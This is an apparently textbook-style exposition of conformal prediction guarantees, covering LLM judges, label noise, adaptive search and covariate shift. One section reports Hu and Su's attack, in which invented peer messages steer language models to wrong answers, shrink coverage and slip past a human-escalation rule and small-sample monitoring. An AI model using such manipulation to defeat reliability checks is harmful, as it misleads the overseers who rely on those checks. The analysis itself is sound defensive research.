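Sometimes an evaluator can't compute the score she wants but can compute one that is never smaller. Stent and Boullé (2026), in *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators*, show that calibrating on the larger score keeps the guarantee. Neural operators are networks that map one function to another, such as an initial state to a later one. Stent and Boullé divide the error at each point by an estimated error. The score of a run is the smallest multiplier for which the band contains the true solution on 90% of the domain. The conformal quantile of these scores gives a band that covers that much of the domain for 90% of new inputs. This is a compromise between limits for single cells and limits for the whole domain at once.

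The ideal score uses every point of a continuous domain, but a computer evaluates only the points on a grid. For example, when Stent and Boullé calibrated on a coarse grid for Darcy flow and interpolated the results to the finest one, coverage was close to zero for calibration grids of up to 42 × 42 points and reached the target at 84 × 84.

Let s be the ideal score and t a computable score that is never below it. The evaluator computes q from the calibration values of t. For a new input, t is at most q with probability at least 1 − α, by the usual conformal proof. Whenever t is at most q, s is too, because s ≤ t. The band is wider if t is far above s, and Stent and Boullé caution that constructing such a score requires knowing how smooth the solution and the networks are.

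The same argument justifies calibrating without reference solutions when a stability constant C is available. The ideal score is then the true error, and C times the residual is an upper bound that can be computed without the true solution. In the linear example, if the conformal quantile of the residual is 0.01, the error of a new prediction is at most 100 × 0.01 = 1 with 90% probability. The residual alone cannot serve as the upper bound, because the prediction (1, 0) has an error 100 times as large as its residual.

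## Language-model judges and imperfect reference measurements

An evaluator uses a language-model judge as the error signal for a written summary because a summary has no governing equation from which to compute a residual. On a scale from 1 to 5, the true error can be 5 minus the human rating, and the approximate error 5 minus the judge's rating. The gap is then the judge's rating minus the human rating, which is positive when the judge's rating is higher.

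### Calibration on a five-point scale

Suppose an evaluator has 99 summaries with both ratings and used none of them to write the judge's prompt. The gaps are:

| Judge's rating minus human rating | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of summaries | 5 | 10 | 40 | 35 | 7 | 2 |

She uses the absolute gap as the score. At α = 0.1, k is 0.9 × 100 = 90. The gap is 0 or 1 for 85 summaries and 2 for another 12, so the 90th smallest score is 2 and q = 2. The set of plausible human ratings for a new summary contains every rating within two points of the judge's. This set is {3, 4, 5} if the judge gives a 5, {2, 3, 4, 5} if it gives a 4, and the whole scale if it gives a 3.

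Ties have a large effect here because the score takes so few values. A margin of 1 would have covered 85 of the 99 calibration summaries, and a margin of 2 covers 97, so the evaluator gets about 97% coverage when she asked for 90%. If the absolute gap had been 1 instead of 2 for five of the summaries, q would have dropped to 1 and most sets would have lost one or two ratings.

A one-sided score can help if she only wants to know whether a summary is good enough. The 90th smallest signed gap is 1, so a judge's rating of 4 implies a human rating of at least 3 at the 90% level. The two-sided set for the same summary includes 2.

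Panels often report an average rating, such as 4.33, which the evaluator may round to the nearest whole number before calibrating. The bound then applies to the rounded rating. Rounding changes the average of three whole-number ratings by at most a third of a point, so the evaluator can recover a bound on the average by widening the interval by a third of a point at each end.

### What three or four ratings out of five are worth

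Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, applied the two-sided procedure to SummEval, a public dataset of machine-written summaries. Three people had rated each summary for coherence, relevance, fluency and factual consistency with the article. The study used 240 summaries, eight for each of 30 articles, and averaged the results over 20 random splits into calibration and test halves. The table gives the average number of ratings in the prediction set at the 90% level.

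| Judge | Coherence | Relevance | Consistency | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4.51 | 3.17 | 4.76 | 4.99 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.04 | 2.82 | 4.97 | 4.93 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 3.62 | 2.99 | 4.48 | 4.76 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.47 | 3.06 | 4.98 | 4.99 |

Coverage was between 92.8% and 100% in all 16 cases. Ties explain much of the coverage above the target. For Llama's coherence ratings, lowering the target from 90% to 80% reduced coverage only from 94.7% to 94.5%. The splits probably separated individual summaries rather than whole articles. If so, both halves contained summaries of the same articles, and coverage on new articles could be lower.

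A set of all five ratings contains no information. A set of four excludes only one rating, so the evaluator learns from {2, 3, 4, 5} that the summary is probably not among the very worst. The set {3, 4, 5} is enough to accept a summary if she requires at least a 3, but she can't use it to distinguish a mediocre summary from an excellent one. The judge may add little information even in this case. If 90% of all human ratings were 3 or higher, she could report {3, 4, 5} for every summary without using a judge.

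Gupta and Kumar propose using the size of the prediction set to judge how far to trust an individual rating. Across all judges and criteria, set size had a rank correlation of 0.576 with the actual difference between the judge's and human's ratings. But within a single criterion, the correlation was only 0.34 for consistency, 0.16 for coherence, 0.15 for fluency and −0.01 for relevance. The pooled correlation is higher largely because q is larger for the criteria on which the judges make larger errors.

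For one judge, one criterion and one calibration set, q is a single number, so the size of the set depends only on the judge's rating. With q = 2, a rating of 5 always gives a set of three ratings and a rating of 3 always gives a set of five, because the scale ends at 5. Gupta and Kumar also found that different judges tend to assign large sets to the same summaries. Two judges with the same q will assign equally small sets to any summary they both rate 5, however hard it is to judge, so this finding doesn't support their conclusion that set size reflects difficulty. They suggest accepting the judge's rating if the set has at most two members and considering a human rating if it has five. With q = 2, no rating meets the first condition, because every set has at least three members.

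### Correcting the judge's bias first

In an earlier study, *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) obtained much narrower intervals on the same dataset. They compared nine conformal methods, most of which don't centre the interval on the judge's rating. In R2CCP, the method they considered best, a small neural network estimates a distribution of the human rating from the probabilities that the judge assigns to each possible rating. The nonconformity score is high when the estimated density at the actual human rating is low. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest rating whose density is above the calibrated threshold.

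Both studies used Qwen2.5 72B as a judge. In the table, the span is the highest rating in the interval minus the lowest. When the ratings are whole numbers, the span is one less than the number of ratings in the interval.

| Criterion | Average difference between judge and human | Span, absolute gap (Gupta and Kumar) | Span, R2CCP (Sheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.98 | 2.62 | 2.43 |
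| Relevance | 0.90 | 1.99 | 1.98 |
| Consistency | 1.24 | 3.48 | 0.59 |
| Fluency | 1.96 | 3.76 | 0.95 |

The prompts, samples and rounding differed, so small differences mean little. But the spans for consistency and fluency are so different that the choice of score is the most likely reason. The judge's fluency ratings were about two points from the human average, and presumably too low, since most SummEval summaries are fluent. An interval centred on the judge's rating has to be wide enough to cover this bias, whereas a fitted model can remove it. When Sheng and colleagues replaced the judge's fluency rating with the midpoint of the interval, the average difference fell from 1.96 to 0.49. The rank correlation with the human ratings rose only from 0.31 to 0.34, so the judge remained poor at ranking summaries by fluency. Gupta and Kumar's conclusion that fluency and consistency are the least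 reliable criteria therefore applies to the raw ratings, and calibration with a different score can reverse it. Because human fluency ratings vary little, a fixed interval near the top of the scale might do almost as well as the calibrated judge.

Sheng and colleagues also round each end of an interval to the nearest possible rating. On a scale of whole numbers, [2.2, 3.9], which contains only the rating 3, becomes [2, 4]. Rounding cannot reduce coverage, because an end that moves inward passes only values that no rater can give. In one test on explanations of logical inferences, rounding raised coverage from 86.0% to 95.5% while the average width stayed at 1.91.

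### Coverage below the target

Some of Sheng and colleagues' methods missed the 90% coverage target by a wide margin. On four sets of about 200 reasoning tasks each, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, a method based on estimated histograms covered only 69% to 79% of human ratings before rounding. A departure from the conformal procedure is a more likely explanation than the small calibration sets Sheng and colleagues suggest. Split conformal prediction reaches its target on average with any number of calibration cases, and these figures are averages over 30 random splits. The histogram method also covered only 83% of relevance ratings on SummEval, which had about 800 calibration cases. The study describes a division into calibration and test halves but no separate part for fitting the models. If the same cases were used for fitting and calibration, the scores were not fixed in advance and the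 coverage guarantee did not apply.

*Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) proposes combining the intervals of several judges. The method takes weighted averages of their lower and upper endpoints, then calibrates the resulting interval on a further 10% of the data. As in two-sided quantile regression, the score is the distance by which the human rating falls outside the interval. This second calibration should restore 90% coverage even if the individual judges' intervals cover less than that.

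The reported results do not show this. With the histogram method, the combined interval covered 71% to 79% of human ratings on the reasoning tasks. A working second calibration would have widened the intervals until coverage reached the target, but the combined interval's coverage and width were close to the averages for the three judges. The figures for single judges match those of Sheng and colleagues to the last digit, even though the data were divided differently, so Liu probably took them from the earlier study. The theorem is sound if the weights are fixed beforehand, but the experiment is poor evidence that several judges are better than one.

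The judges in all three studies date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models may agree better with human raters, but an evaluator would have to calibrate them on her own task to find out. Those results would apply to new outputs from the same source, provided nobody had optimized the outputs against the judge.

### When noise makes the bound conservative

Human raters disagree, so the recorded rating may differ from the underlying quality, which could be defined, for example, as the average rating from a very large panel. The conformal guarantee covers the rating that a panel of the same kind would record for the new summary. It may also cover the underlying quality, depending on the noise in the ratings.

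Let F(t) be the probability that the score computed from the underlying quality is at most t, and let G(t) be the same probability for the score computed from the recorded rating. Calibration chooses a margin q so that G(q) is at least 1 − α on average. The bound therefore reaches the same coverage for the underlying quality if F(q) is at least G(q). *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) gives this condition.

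Random disagreement usually satisfies this condition because it spreads the recorded gaps. Suppose the underlying gaps follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the raters add independent noise with the same standard deviation. The recorded gaps then have a standard deviation of 0.71, so the 90% margin is about 0.91. A margin of 0.64 would cover 90% of the underlying gaps, and the 0.91 margin covers about 96.5% of them. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) proves similar results for several idealized kinds of noise and concludes that conformal prediction needs no modification in most practical settings. It also shows that an adversary could design noise that breaks the guarantee. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) makes no assumptions about how the labels became corrupted, and finds that coverage can rise or fall depending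 on the distribution of the scores.

The main danger for a language-model judge is that it makes the same mistakes as the raters. If a fifth of summaries contain a serious factual error that both the judge and the raters overlook, the recorded gaps for these summaries are small and the bound appears to hold. Coverage of the underlying quality could then be as low as 70%, although coverage of the recorded ratings is 90%. More ratings from the same kind of rater would not reveal the problem. Sheng and colleagues warn of a similar effect in essay grading, where teachers who underrate certain writing styles would pass this bias on to the calibrated intervals.

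### Correcting for known noise

If the evaluator knows how the noise arises, she can correct for it. *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) describes a method for noise that replaces a rating, with a known probability ρ, by one drawn at random from the whole scale. Let U(q) be the average share of the scale that the set covers. A random rating falls into the set with probability U(q), so

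G(q) = (1 − ρ) F(q) + ρ U(q).

The evaluator can estimate G(q) and U(q) from noisy ratings and solve for F(q). If ρ is 0.2 and the sets contain three of the five ratings on average, 90% coverage of the true rating corresponds to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 84% coverage of the recorded rating. Requiring 90% coverage of the recorded rating would make the sets larger than necessary.

*Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) shows that this recovers the noise-free threshold without any clean ratings. But the formula assumes that the noise depends only on the true rating, not on the text. This is doubtful for human raters, who probably make more mistakes on long or technical texts. The formula also requires the noise rate, and estimating it may require the clean ratings that the method is meant to avoid.

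### When there is no single correct rating

Raters sometimes disagree because a text can reasonably deserve different ratings. Suppose 60% of qualified readers would give every summary a 4 and 40% would give it a 2. A large panel that decides by majority vote always records a 4. If the judge also always gives a 4, every recorded gap is 0, and the calibrated set is {4}. This set always contains the panel's verdict, but only 60% of individual readers' ratings.

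*Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) demonstrates this effect with artificial data in three overlapping classes. The true class of each point is known, but where the classes overlap, even a perfect panel can identify only the most probable one. Prediction sets calibrated on the majority vote covered the true class much less often than intended.

The paper's remedy, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, calibrates on labels drawn from the full range of plausible answers. An evaluator would include several individual ratings of each summary in the calibration set. Ratings of the same summary resemble each other more than they resemble a rating of a new summary, so the calibration ratings and the new rating are not exchangeable. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports that the guaranteed coverage is therefore only 1 − 2α, so an evaluator who wants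 a guaranteed 90% must calibrate at 95%. Drawing one rating at random for each summary would preserve the usual guarantee but waste the other ratings.

She first has to decide whose rating to predict. A majority verdict or an average is suitable if a panel will make the final decision. If individual readers will use the summaries, individual ratings are the better reference.

### Adding two layers of error

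Even without a model of the noise, an evaluator can bound the underlying error if each reference measurement comes with a confidence limit. Let u(x) be an upper limit, computed from the measurement, that is at least as large as the true error e(x) with probability 1 − β or more. As with the upper bounds in the previous section, she calibrates on the limits instead of the unknown true errors, here with the score u(x) − ê(x) and a miscoverage level γ. For a new input, the two layers are:

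1. P( e(x) ≤ u(x) ) ≥ 1 − β, from the confidence limit.
2. P( u(x) ≤ ê(x) + q ) ≥ 1 − γ, from the conformal step.

If both inequalities inside the brackets hold, then e(x) ≤ ê(x) + q. The first fails in at most a fraction β of uses and the second in at most a fraction γ. At least one fails in at most β + γ, even if the failures never coincide, so

P( e(x) ≤ ê(x) + q ) ≥ 1 − β − γ.

The two kinds of failure need not be independent. The evaluator never has to measure the new input, because u(x) appears only in the proof. Any wrong calibration limits do not add to the failure rate, because the conformal step requires only that the limits come from the same procedure, so that the scores are exchangeable.

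The bound on underlying quality is looser when the measurements are less precise. For a panel of r randomly chosen raters on a scale from 1 to 5, Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit 4√(ln(1/β)/(2r)) points from the panel's average, which holds for any distribution of ratings. At β = 0.05, this distance is 2.8 points for three raters and 0.7 points for fifty. The usual panel of three is therefore too small for a useful bound unless the evaluator assumes something about how raters disagree.

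### RRISE as a worked case

*RRISE* applies this argument to a reference that a computer can measure as precisely as needed. The method concerns image classifiers and random noise. If one class wins more than half of the noisy trials in the long run, the winning class stays the same for every image within a certain distance of the original. The distance, called the certified radius, increases with the probability p of the winning class. In earlier work, measuring p took up to 100,000 trials and about 110 seconds per image. RRISE instead calibrates a trained network's estimate of p:

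1. For each calibration image, run the noisy trials and count how often the class predicted by the network wins.
2. Compute a lower confidence limit on the probability of that class, using the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) method with failure probability β.
3. Subtract this limit from the network's estimate, and set δ to the conformal quantile of the differences at level γ.
4. For a new image, report the network's estimate minus δ.

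The reported value is a lower bound on p with probability at least 1 − β − γ. This is true even if the network sometimes predicts the wrong class, because the winning class is at least as probable as any other. If the reported value is above one half and the bound holds, the predicted class must be the winning one, since two classes cannot both have a probability above one half.

The main experiments use β = 0.001 and γ = 0.249. This uneven split makes sense with 10,000 trials per image. If the predicted class wins 90% of them, the lower confidence limit is about 0.9 percentage points below 90% at β = 0.001 and 0.3 points below at β = 0.125. Choosing the smaller β therefore lowers the limit by only about 0.6 points, and it leaves nearly all of the permitted failures for the conformal step, where the errors are larger.

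On four image datasets, the share of test images with a correct prediction and a positive radius was only 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points lower than with 10,000 trials for each new image. Because of the preparation, the method saves computation overall only after 50,000 to 100,000 images. But the guarantee allows a total failure rate of 25%, which is high for a safety certificate. This rate applies to all images, including those without a positive radius, so if 40% of images received a positive radius, up to 62.5% of their certificates could be wrong without violating the guarantee.

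### An approximate test of correctness

A question may have many acceptable answers, but the dataset records only one. *Efficient Conformal Prediction via Cascaded Inference with Expanded Admission* (Fisch, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses a rule to decide which other answers are acceptable. For each calibration question, the method takes the lowest nonconformity score among the acceptable answers. With the chosen probability, the resulting set contains at least one acceptable answer. The usual proof applies as long as the rule makes no mistakes.

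A learned rule, such as a model that recognizes paraphrases, will sometimes accept a wrong answer. Fisch and colleagues sketch a correction in an appendix. They take the best-scoring answer that the rule accepts and consider two events, that its score is below the threshold and that it is correct. They use a separate labelled sample to estimate how often this answer is wrong. This step requires independent draws, not just exchangeability. They also assume that the two events are non-negatively dependent, meaning that answers with good scores are at least as likely to be correct as others. The probability that both events occur is then at least the product of their probabilities. They leave a formal proof and experiments to future work.

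The independence assumption could fail if the model and the rule share a weakness, for example if both favour fluent but false answers. It also improves the guarantee very little when failures are rare. If each of the two events has a probability of 95%, independence gives a joint probability of 90.25%, while adding the failure rates guarantees at least 90% without any assumption about dependence.

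## Why adaptive choice of inputs breaks the guarantee

All the bounds so far rely on the new gap being equally likely to take any rank among the calibration gaps. An evaluator who searches for failures breaks this condition, because she picks the new input by a rule she did not apply to the calibration inputs.

In the example with 19 calibration gaps, the 90% bound failed in two of the 20 possible assignments, when one of the two largest gaps belonged to the new wing section. That count requires no assumption, but giving each assignment a probability of 1/20 requires exchangeability. Suppose a search makes each of the two largest gaps five times as likely as any other to belong to the new section. The two failing assignments then have a combined probability of 10/28, so the bound fails about 36% of the time. Line 1 of the proof, that the scores are exchangeable, is false for this search,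 so line 2, which gives every rank a probability of 1/(n + 1), no longer follows. The later lines about positions in a list are still correct, but the probabilities to be added are no longer equal.

In *Confidence on the Focal*, Jin and Ren (2024) trace the failure to the same point. If someone knows all n + 1 cases but not which one is new, exchangeability makes each equally likely to be the new one. If they also learn that a search selected the new case, those probabilities depend on the search and are generally hard to work out.

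The bound can still hold when its guarantee is void, because the effect on coverage depends on how the search finds its inputs. A search that favours small gaps would make the bound hold more than 90% of the time. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents that generate their own training data and evaluations: violating a theorem's assumptions voids the certificate but does not prove the conclusion false.

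### Moving to a harder region

Suppose 90% of wing sections operate at moderate angles to the airflow and 10% operate close to stall, where the flow separates from the wing. The engineer's margin covers 95% of the moderate cases and 45% of those near stall, so overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. A search for large errors will soon concentrate on inputs near stall. If 70% of its inputs are near stall, coverage falls to 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 45% = 60%.

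Only the mix of inputs has changed, which statisticians call covariate shift. The model, the error signal, the margin and the distribution of the gap at any given input are the same as before. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a bound with 90% coverage at every input would keep that coverage under any such shift, but no method can give a useful bound of that kind for every distribution.

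### A limit on the loss of coverage

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to the same event. For the two mixes of wing sections, it is 0.6 because the probability of a case near stall rises from 10% to 70%.

Let P be the distribution of the calibration cases and Q that of the searched cases, where a case consists of an input and its true error. If the search does not use the calibration set, the total variation (TV) distance between P and Q limits how much coverage can drop under the shift from P to Q.

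1. For a fixed calibration set, q is a fixed number. "The gap is at most q" is then an event, and its probability under Q is at least its probability under P minus TV.
2. Averaged over calibration sets, the probability under P is at least 1 − α, by the usual guarantee.

Therefore

coverage under Q ≥ 1 − α − TV.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) gives a short derivation of this kind. In the example, the lower limit on coverage is 0.9 − 0.6 = 30%, while the actual coverage is 60%. The limit is lower because it allows for a worst case in which the bound always holds for the inputs that the search drops and always fails for their replacements. Here, the search moves 60% of its draws from a group with 95% coverage to one with 45%, so coverage falls by 0.6 × (95 − 45) = 30 percentage points.

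A narrow search makes the limit even looser. If the engineer examines only a range of thicknesses containing 5% of the calibration distribution, TV is 0.95 and the limit is below zero, even if the gaps in that range are no different from those elsewhere. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that their proof of a similar limit uses only the distance between the distributions of the scores, which may be much smaller and would be zero in this example. But the engineer would need the true errors of the searched inputs to measure the distribution of their gaps.

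Correia and Louizos consider it impractical to estimate TV without knowing the two probability densities. They replace it with a distance that is easy to compute from samples of scores and bounds the loss of coverage averaged over all values of α. The simplest version also requires true answers from the new distribution. A second version avoids this requirement for classification, where one can compute the score of every possible answer.

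### Selecting on the error signal

Coverage can also fall sharply when no region is harder than another. Let the true error e and the signal's noise be independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error e can be negative if it is the logarithm of an error. Let ê = e + noise. The gap e − ê is then −noise, which has the same distribution as the noise, so 90% of gaps are at most 1.28. With a large calibration set, the engineer's upper limit on e is ê + 1.28.

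Now she computes ê for 100 random designs and picks the design with the smallest value.

1. The variance of ê is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41. The smallest of 100 standard normal values is −2.51 on average, so the smallest ê is about −2.51 × 1.41 = −3.55.
2. The true error and the noise contribute equally to the variance of ê. Given ê, the true error therefore has mean ê/2 and variance 1/2. For ê = −3.55, the true error averages −1.77 and the gap averages 1.77, with a standard deviation of 0.71.
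3. The bound holds if the gap is at most 1.28. This is 0.69 standard deviations below the average gap, which gives a probability of about 24%. The smallest ê varies from one set of 100 designs to the next, and allowing for this raises the figure to 26%.

The engineer would report a true error of at most −2.3, although a typical value for the selected design is −1.8. That design had the smallest ê partly because its error was small and partly because its noise was strongly negative. Her margin allows for the noise on a random design, which is usually less misleading. Economists call this effect the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

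A larger search makes the problem worse:

| Designs compared | Coverage of the upper limit for the smallest ê |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 100 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 9% |

Halving the noise shrinks the margin to 0.64 and raises coverage for the smallest of 100 to 57%. Coverage approaches 90% only as the noise becomes very small compared with the differences in true error.

This is still a shift in the distribution of inputs, since the engineer computes ê from the input. But she can't avoid it by staying away from a known bad region, because the noise has the same distribution whether the true error is large or small. The general limit doesn't help either, because the total variation distance between the smallest of 100 values of ê and a single random value is about 0.94, which puts the limit below zero.

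A tester looking for failures picks the largest ê instead. By symmetry, the largest of 100 values is about 3.55, the true error averages 1.77 and the gap averages −1.77. The upper limit of 4.83 fails less than once in 10,000 searches. The lower limit, ê − 1.28, is about 2.27 and holds only 26% of the time. The tester has probably found an input with a larger error than most, but on average the true error is only half of ê. If she records failures without running the solver, she will exaggerate them.

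Real data can show a similar effect. Jin and Ren cite a drug-discovery analysis in which Jin and Candès calibrated prediction sets at a failure rate of 1%. Among the compounds of interest, those whose set contained only the label "active", more than 30% of the sets were wrong. If 1% of all sets were wrong, these compounds could have made up at most about 3% of the total. Jin and Ren describe the same risk in medicine. If a doctor reviews only the patients with large prediction sets, more than a fraction α of the small, unreviewed sets could be wrong. In their own experiments on drug discovery and health risks, ordinary conformal sets covered selected cases sometimes too rarely and sometimes too often.

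### Feedback from earlier results

In the examples so far, the search did not use the calibration results. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) studies a protein engineer who does use earlier measurements. She measures the fitness of some proteins, such as how brightly they fluoresce, fits a model to the results and designs a new protein that the model predicts to be fitter. The new protein comes from a different distribution than the measured ones and also depends on them. Fannjiang and colleagues call this feedback covariate shift. It also occurs in active learning and Bayesian optimization, which use past measurements to choose the next one.

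Suppose a tester has nine calibration gaps, so her 90% margin is the largest of them. She takes the wing section with that gap, alters its shape slightly and applies the bound to the result. If the alteration is equally likely to raise or lower the gap, the bound fails half the time. If she had instead picked one of the nine sections at random, a very small alteration would break the bound only if she had picked the section with the largest gap and the gap then rose. The probability of this is 1/9 × 1/2, or about 6%. The kind of alteration is the same in both cases, so the higher failure rate comes from using the measured gaps to choose the section.

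The limit derived above does not cover this tester because it assumes that the search ignores the calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a version that holds for any form of dependence. For each calibration case, they swap that case with the new one and take the total variation distance between the distributions of the full list before and after the swap. With unweighted calibration, coverage falls below 1 − α by at most the sum of these distances divided by n + 1.

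Retraining the model under test causes a further problem because it changes the true error e(x), whereas a protein's fitness does not depend on the engineer's model. The old calibration gaps then come from a model that is no longer in use, so the margin may be too wide or too narrow. Jabbary and Ghanavati's old margin similarly became too narrow when a correction step changed their network's output. Measuring the gaps again does not help if the calibration inputs were also added to the training set.

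These effects accumulate if the cycle repeats. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) note in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* that earlier versions of conformal prediction don't cover many of the shifts that arise when a system repeatedly collects its own data. They prove that the method can in theory handle any joint distribution, but say the most general version takes far too much computation to be practical.

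An evaluator can also introduce feedback without searching for inputs, by using the calibration set to choose between error signals. Liang and colleagues' correction for this kind of selection requires exchangeable data, and they leave open whether it can be adapted to non-exchangeable data.

The miscoverage level α must not depend on the results either. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) warns that a user who finds an interval too wide and then lowers the coverage level loses the guarantee. Suppose the engineer has 19 independent calibration inputs. She reports the largest gap as a 95% margin if it is below her tolerance, and otherwise reports the second largest as a 90% margin. If the largest gap is below her tolerance in half of all calibration draws, the margins she reports as 95% have an average coverage of only 91.6%, because she uses that label only when her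 calibration set happens to contain no large gap.

### Adaptive choices that do no harm

A rule for choosing inputs preserves the guarantee if it treats the calibration inputs and the new input alike. For example, the engineer may decide before calibration to consider only inputs with an approximate error below 0.1. She applies this filter to the calibration inputs as well and computes the margin from those that pass. This is group-wise calibration with a single group, and it likewise shrinks the calibration set. If 5% of inputs pass, only about ten of 200 calibration inputs remain.

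A selection rule can break the guarantee even if it ignores true errors. The engineer who chose the smallest of 100 values of ê never looked at a true error, but her new input had to have a smaller ê than 99 others, and the calibration inputs did not. One can check a rule by imagining the new input swapped with a calibration input and asking whether the rule would still have made the same selection. Jin and Ren correct for selection by calibrating only on the inputs that pass this test.

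*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) describes an adaptive procedure that preserves the guarantee. An AI agent answers each question several times, and the score is the rank of the correct answer when the answers are sorted by frequency. To save computation, the evaluator stops sampling once the most common answer seems settled, so some questions get more samples than others. The paper argues that the scores remain exchangeable because the stopping rule uses only the question and the agent's answers. A rule that also used the correct answer would break exchangeability, because the evaluator could apply it to calibration questions but not to a new one. Stopping early may change the size of the prediction sets, but it doesn't change the guaranteed coverage.

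The guarantee holds even if an adaptive search produced the archive of inputs, as long as the evaluator draws both the calibration inputs and the new input from it at random. It no longer holds if she instead uses the signal to pick the worst-looking of the remaining inputs.

### When the same question gets a different answer

A language model's error on a question can change without retraining, because its answer depends on the other text it receives. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, tested this on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. The nonconformity score was one minus the probability the model gave the correct option, and the prediction set contained every option whose probability was high enough.

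They calibrated on answers each model gave alone, then showed the model the same question with an invented conversation in which other models, its "peers", stated their answers. The table gives average coverage over three runs.

| Peers' answers | Coverage (target 90%) |
|---|---|
| None | 90.0% |
| All wrong | 73.9% |
| Mixed | 94.2% |
| All correct | 94.1% |

In one run, the wrong answers removed the correct option from the prediction set for 19.8% of test items and added it for 3.2%, so coverage fell by 16.6 percentage points.

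The distribution of the error given the question changed, much as if someone had retrained the model. The questions stayed the same, so this is not covariate shift. Weighting the calibration questions by a density ratio would have no effect, because the ratio is 1 for every question. The total variation distance between the two sets of questions is also 0, although coverage fell by 16 points. The limit above therefore defines a case as an input together with its true error. Chin's withdrawn theorem on chained networks failed for a similar reason, because it compared only the inputs.

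Hu and Su also consider counting the peers' messages as part of the input. The shift would then be a covariate shift, which a density ratio could correct if the messages came from a fixed distribution. But an attacker can write the messages after calibration and change them in response to any correction, so there is no fixed distribution to estimate.

The effect varies by model. With a separate threshold for each model, coverage under unanimous wrong answers was 61% for Qwen2.5-7B, 72% for Llama-3.1-8B and 74% for Mistral-7B, but still 90% for Gemma-2-9B. Coverage was only 63% for the larger Qwen2.5-32B, though one larger model is little evidence about model size in general.

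An attacker can do more damage by choosing which questions to attack. Hu and Su combined the four models into one predictor and attacked only the 10% of questions on which it was least confident. An attacker can identify these questions without knowing the correct answers. Coverage on them fell from 92.2% to 51.9%, while overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%. Someone checking 200 answers to monitor coverage could easily miss such a small overall drop. When Hu and Su attacked every question, overall coverage fell to about 76%. Anyone who expected 90% and checked 200 answers would almost certainly notice that drop, although Hu and Su call this figure reassuring too.

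The failure also affects decisions. Under a published safety rule, the system acts on its own if the prediction set contains a single answer and asks a human otherwise. When the peers changed the combined predictor's top answer from right to wrong, the prediction set contained only the wrong answer in 12% of cases, compared with 71% for Qwen2.5-32B alone.

Calibrating on answers given under the same pressure restored coverage to 90%, but the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. This calibration also requires knowing in advance which questions an attacker will target. The test is severe because six invented statements in a row all support the same wrong option, and Hu and Su have not demonstrated the attack in a deployed system. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may resist such pressure better or worse. The problem could still arise without an attacker, for example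 if a tester varies the text around a question while searching for failures but keeps using a margin calibrated on the question alone.

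## Reweighting the calibration sample

The simplest way to restore the guarantee is to calibrate on inputs produced by the search. The evaluator freezes the search rule, runs it repeatedly, measures the true errors of the inputs it returns, and computes a new margin from the gaps between the approximate and true errors. If the runs are independent, the next input from the same rule is exchangeable with the calibration inputs, so the original proof applies.

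### Recalibrating on a frozen rule

The engineer who kept the design with the smallest of 100 approximate errors had a margin of 1.28, which covered the selected design only 26% of the time. To recalibrate, she could repeat the whole search 99 times with new random designs and run the solver on the 99 winners. The 90% margin calculated from the winners' gaps would be about 2.8. For a winner with an approximate error of −3.55, she would then report a true error of at most −0.8 instead of −2.3. This requires 99 solver runs and 9,900 evaluations of the error signal.

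She doesn't need to know how the search distorts the distribution of inputs. Recalibration also works if the search finds inputs that an ordinary sample would never contain, or if it changes the distribution of the error at a given input. Hu and Su's calibration under peer pressure is an example.

However, the rule has to stay fixed. If the engineer uses the 99 results to improve her search, the next input comes from a different rule and she needs a new sample. A search that keeps altering its latest shape produces inputs that resemble one another, so she should take only one input from each independent run. A search that always returns the same input needs a random element, such as a random starting shape, to create a distribution to sample from.

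A stable margin takes a hundred or more runs with known true errors. That may be too many if each reference measurement takes days or the search rule changes every week. But the evaluator may already have a few hundred ordinary inputs with known errors. She can reuse these if she gives more weight to the ones that resemble the inputs from the search.

### The weighted quantile

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to reweight the calibration sample without losing the guarantee. Their method uses the density ratio w(x), which is how much more likely the input x is under the search than under ordinary sampling.

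1. Compute w(xᵢ) for each calibration input and w(x) for the new one, and let W be the sum of all n + 1 values.
2. Give each calibration score the share w(xᵢ)/W. Assign the remaining share, w(x)/W, to a score of infinity, which stands for the unknown score of the new input.
3. Go through the scores from smallest to largest and add up their shares. The margin q(x) is the first score at which the total reaches 1 − α.

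If all the ratios are equal, every share is 1/(n + 1) and this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

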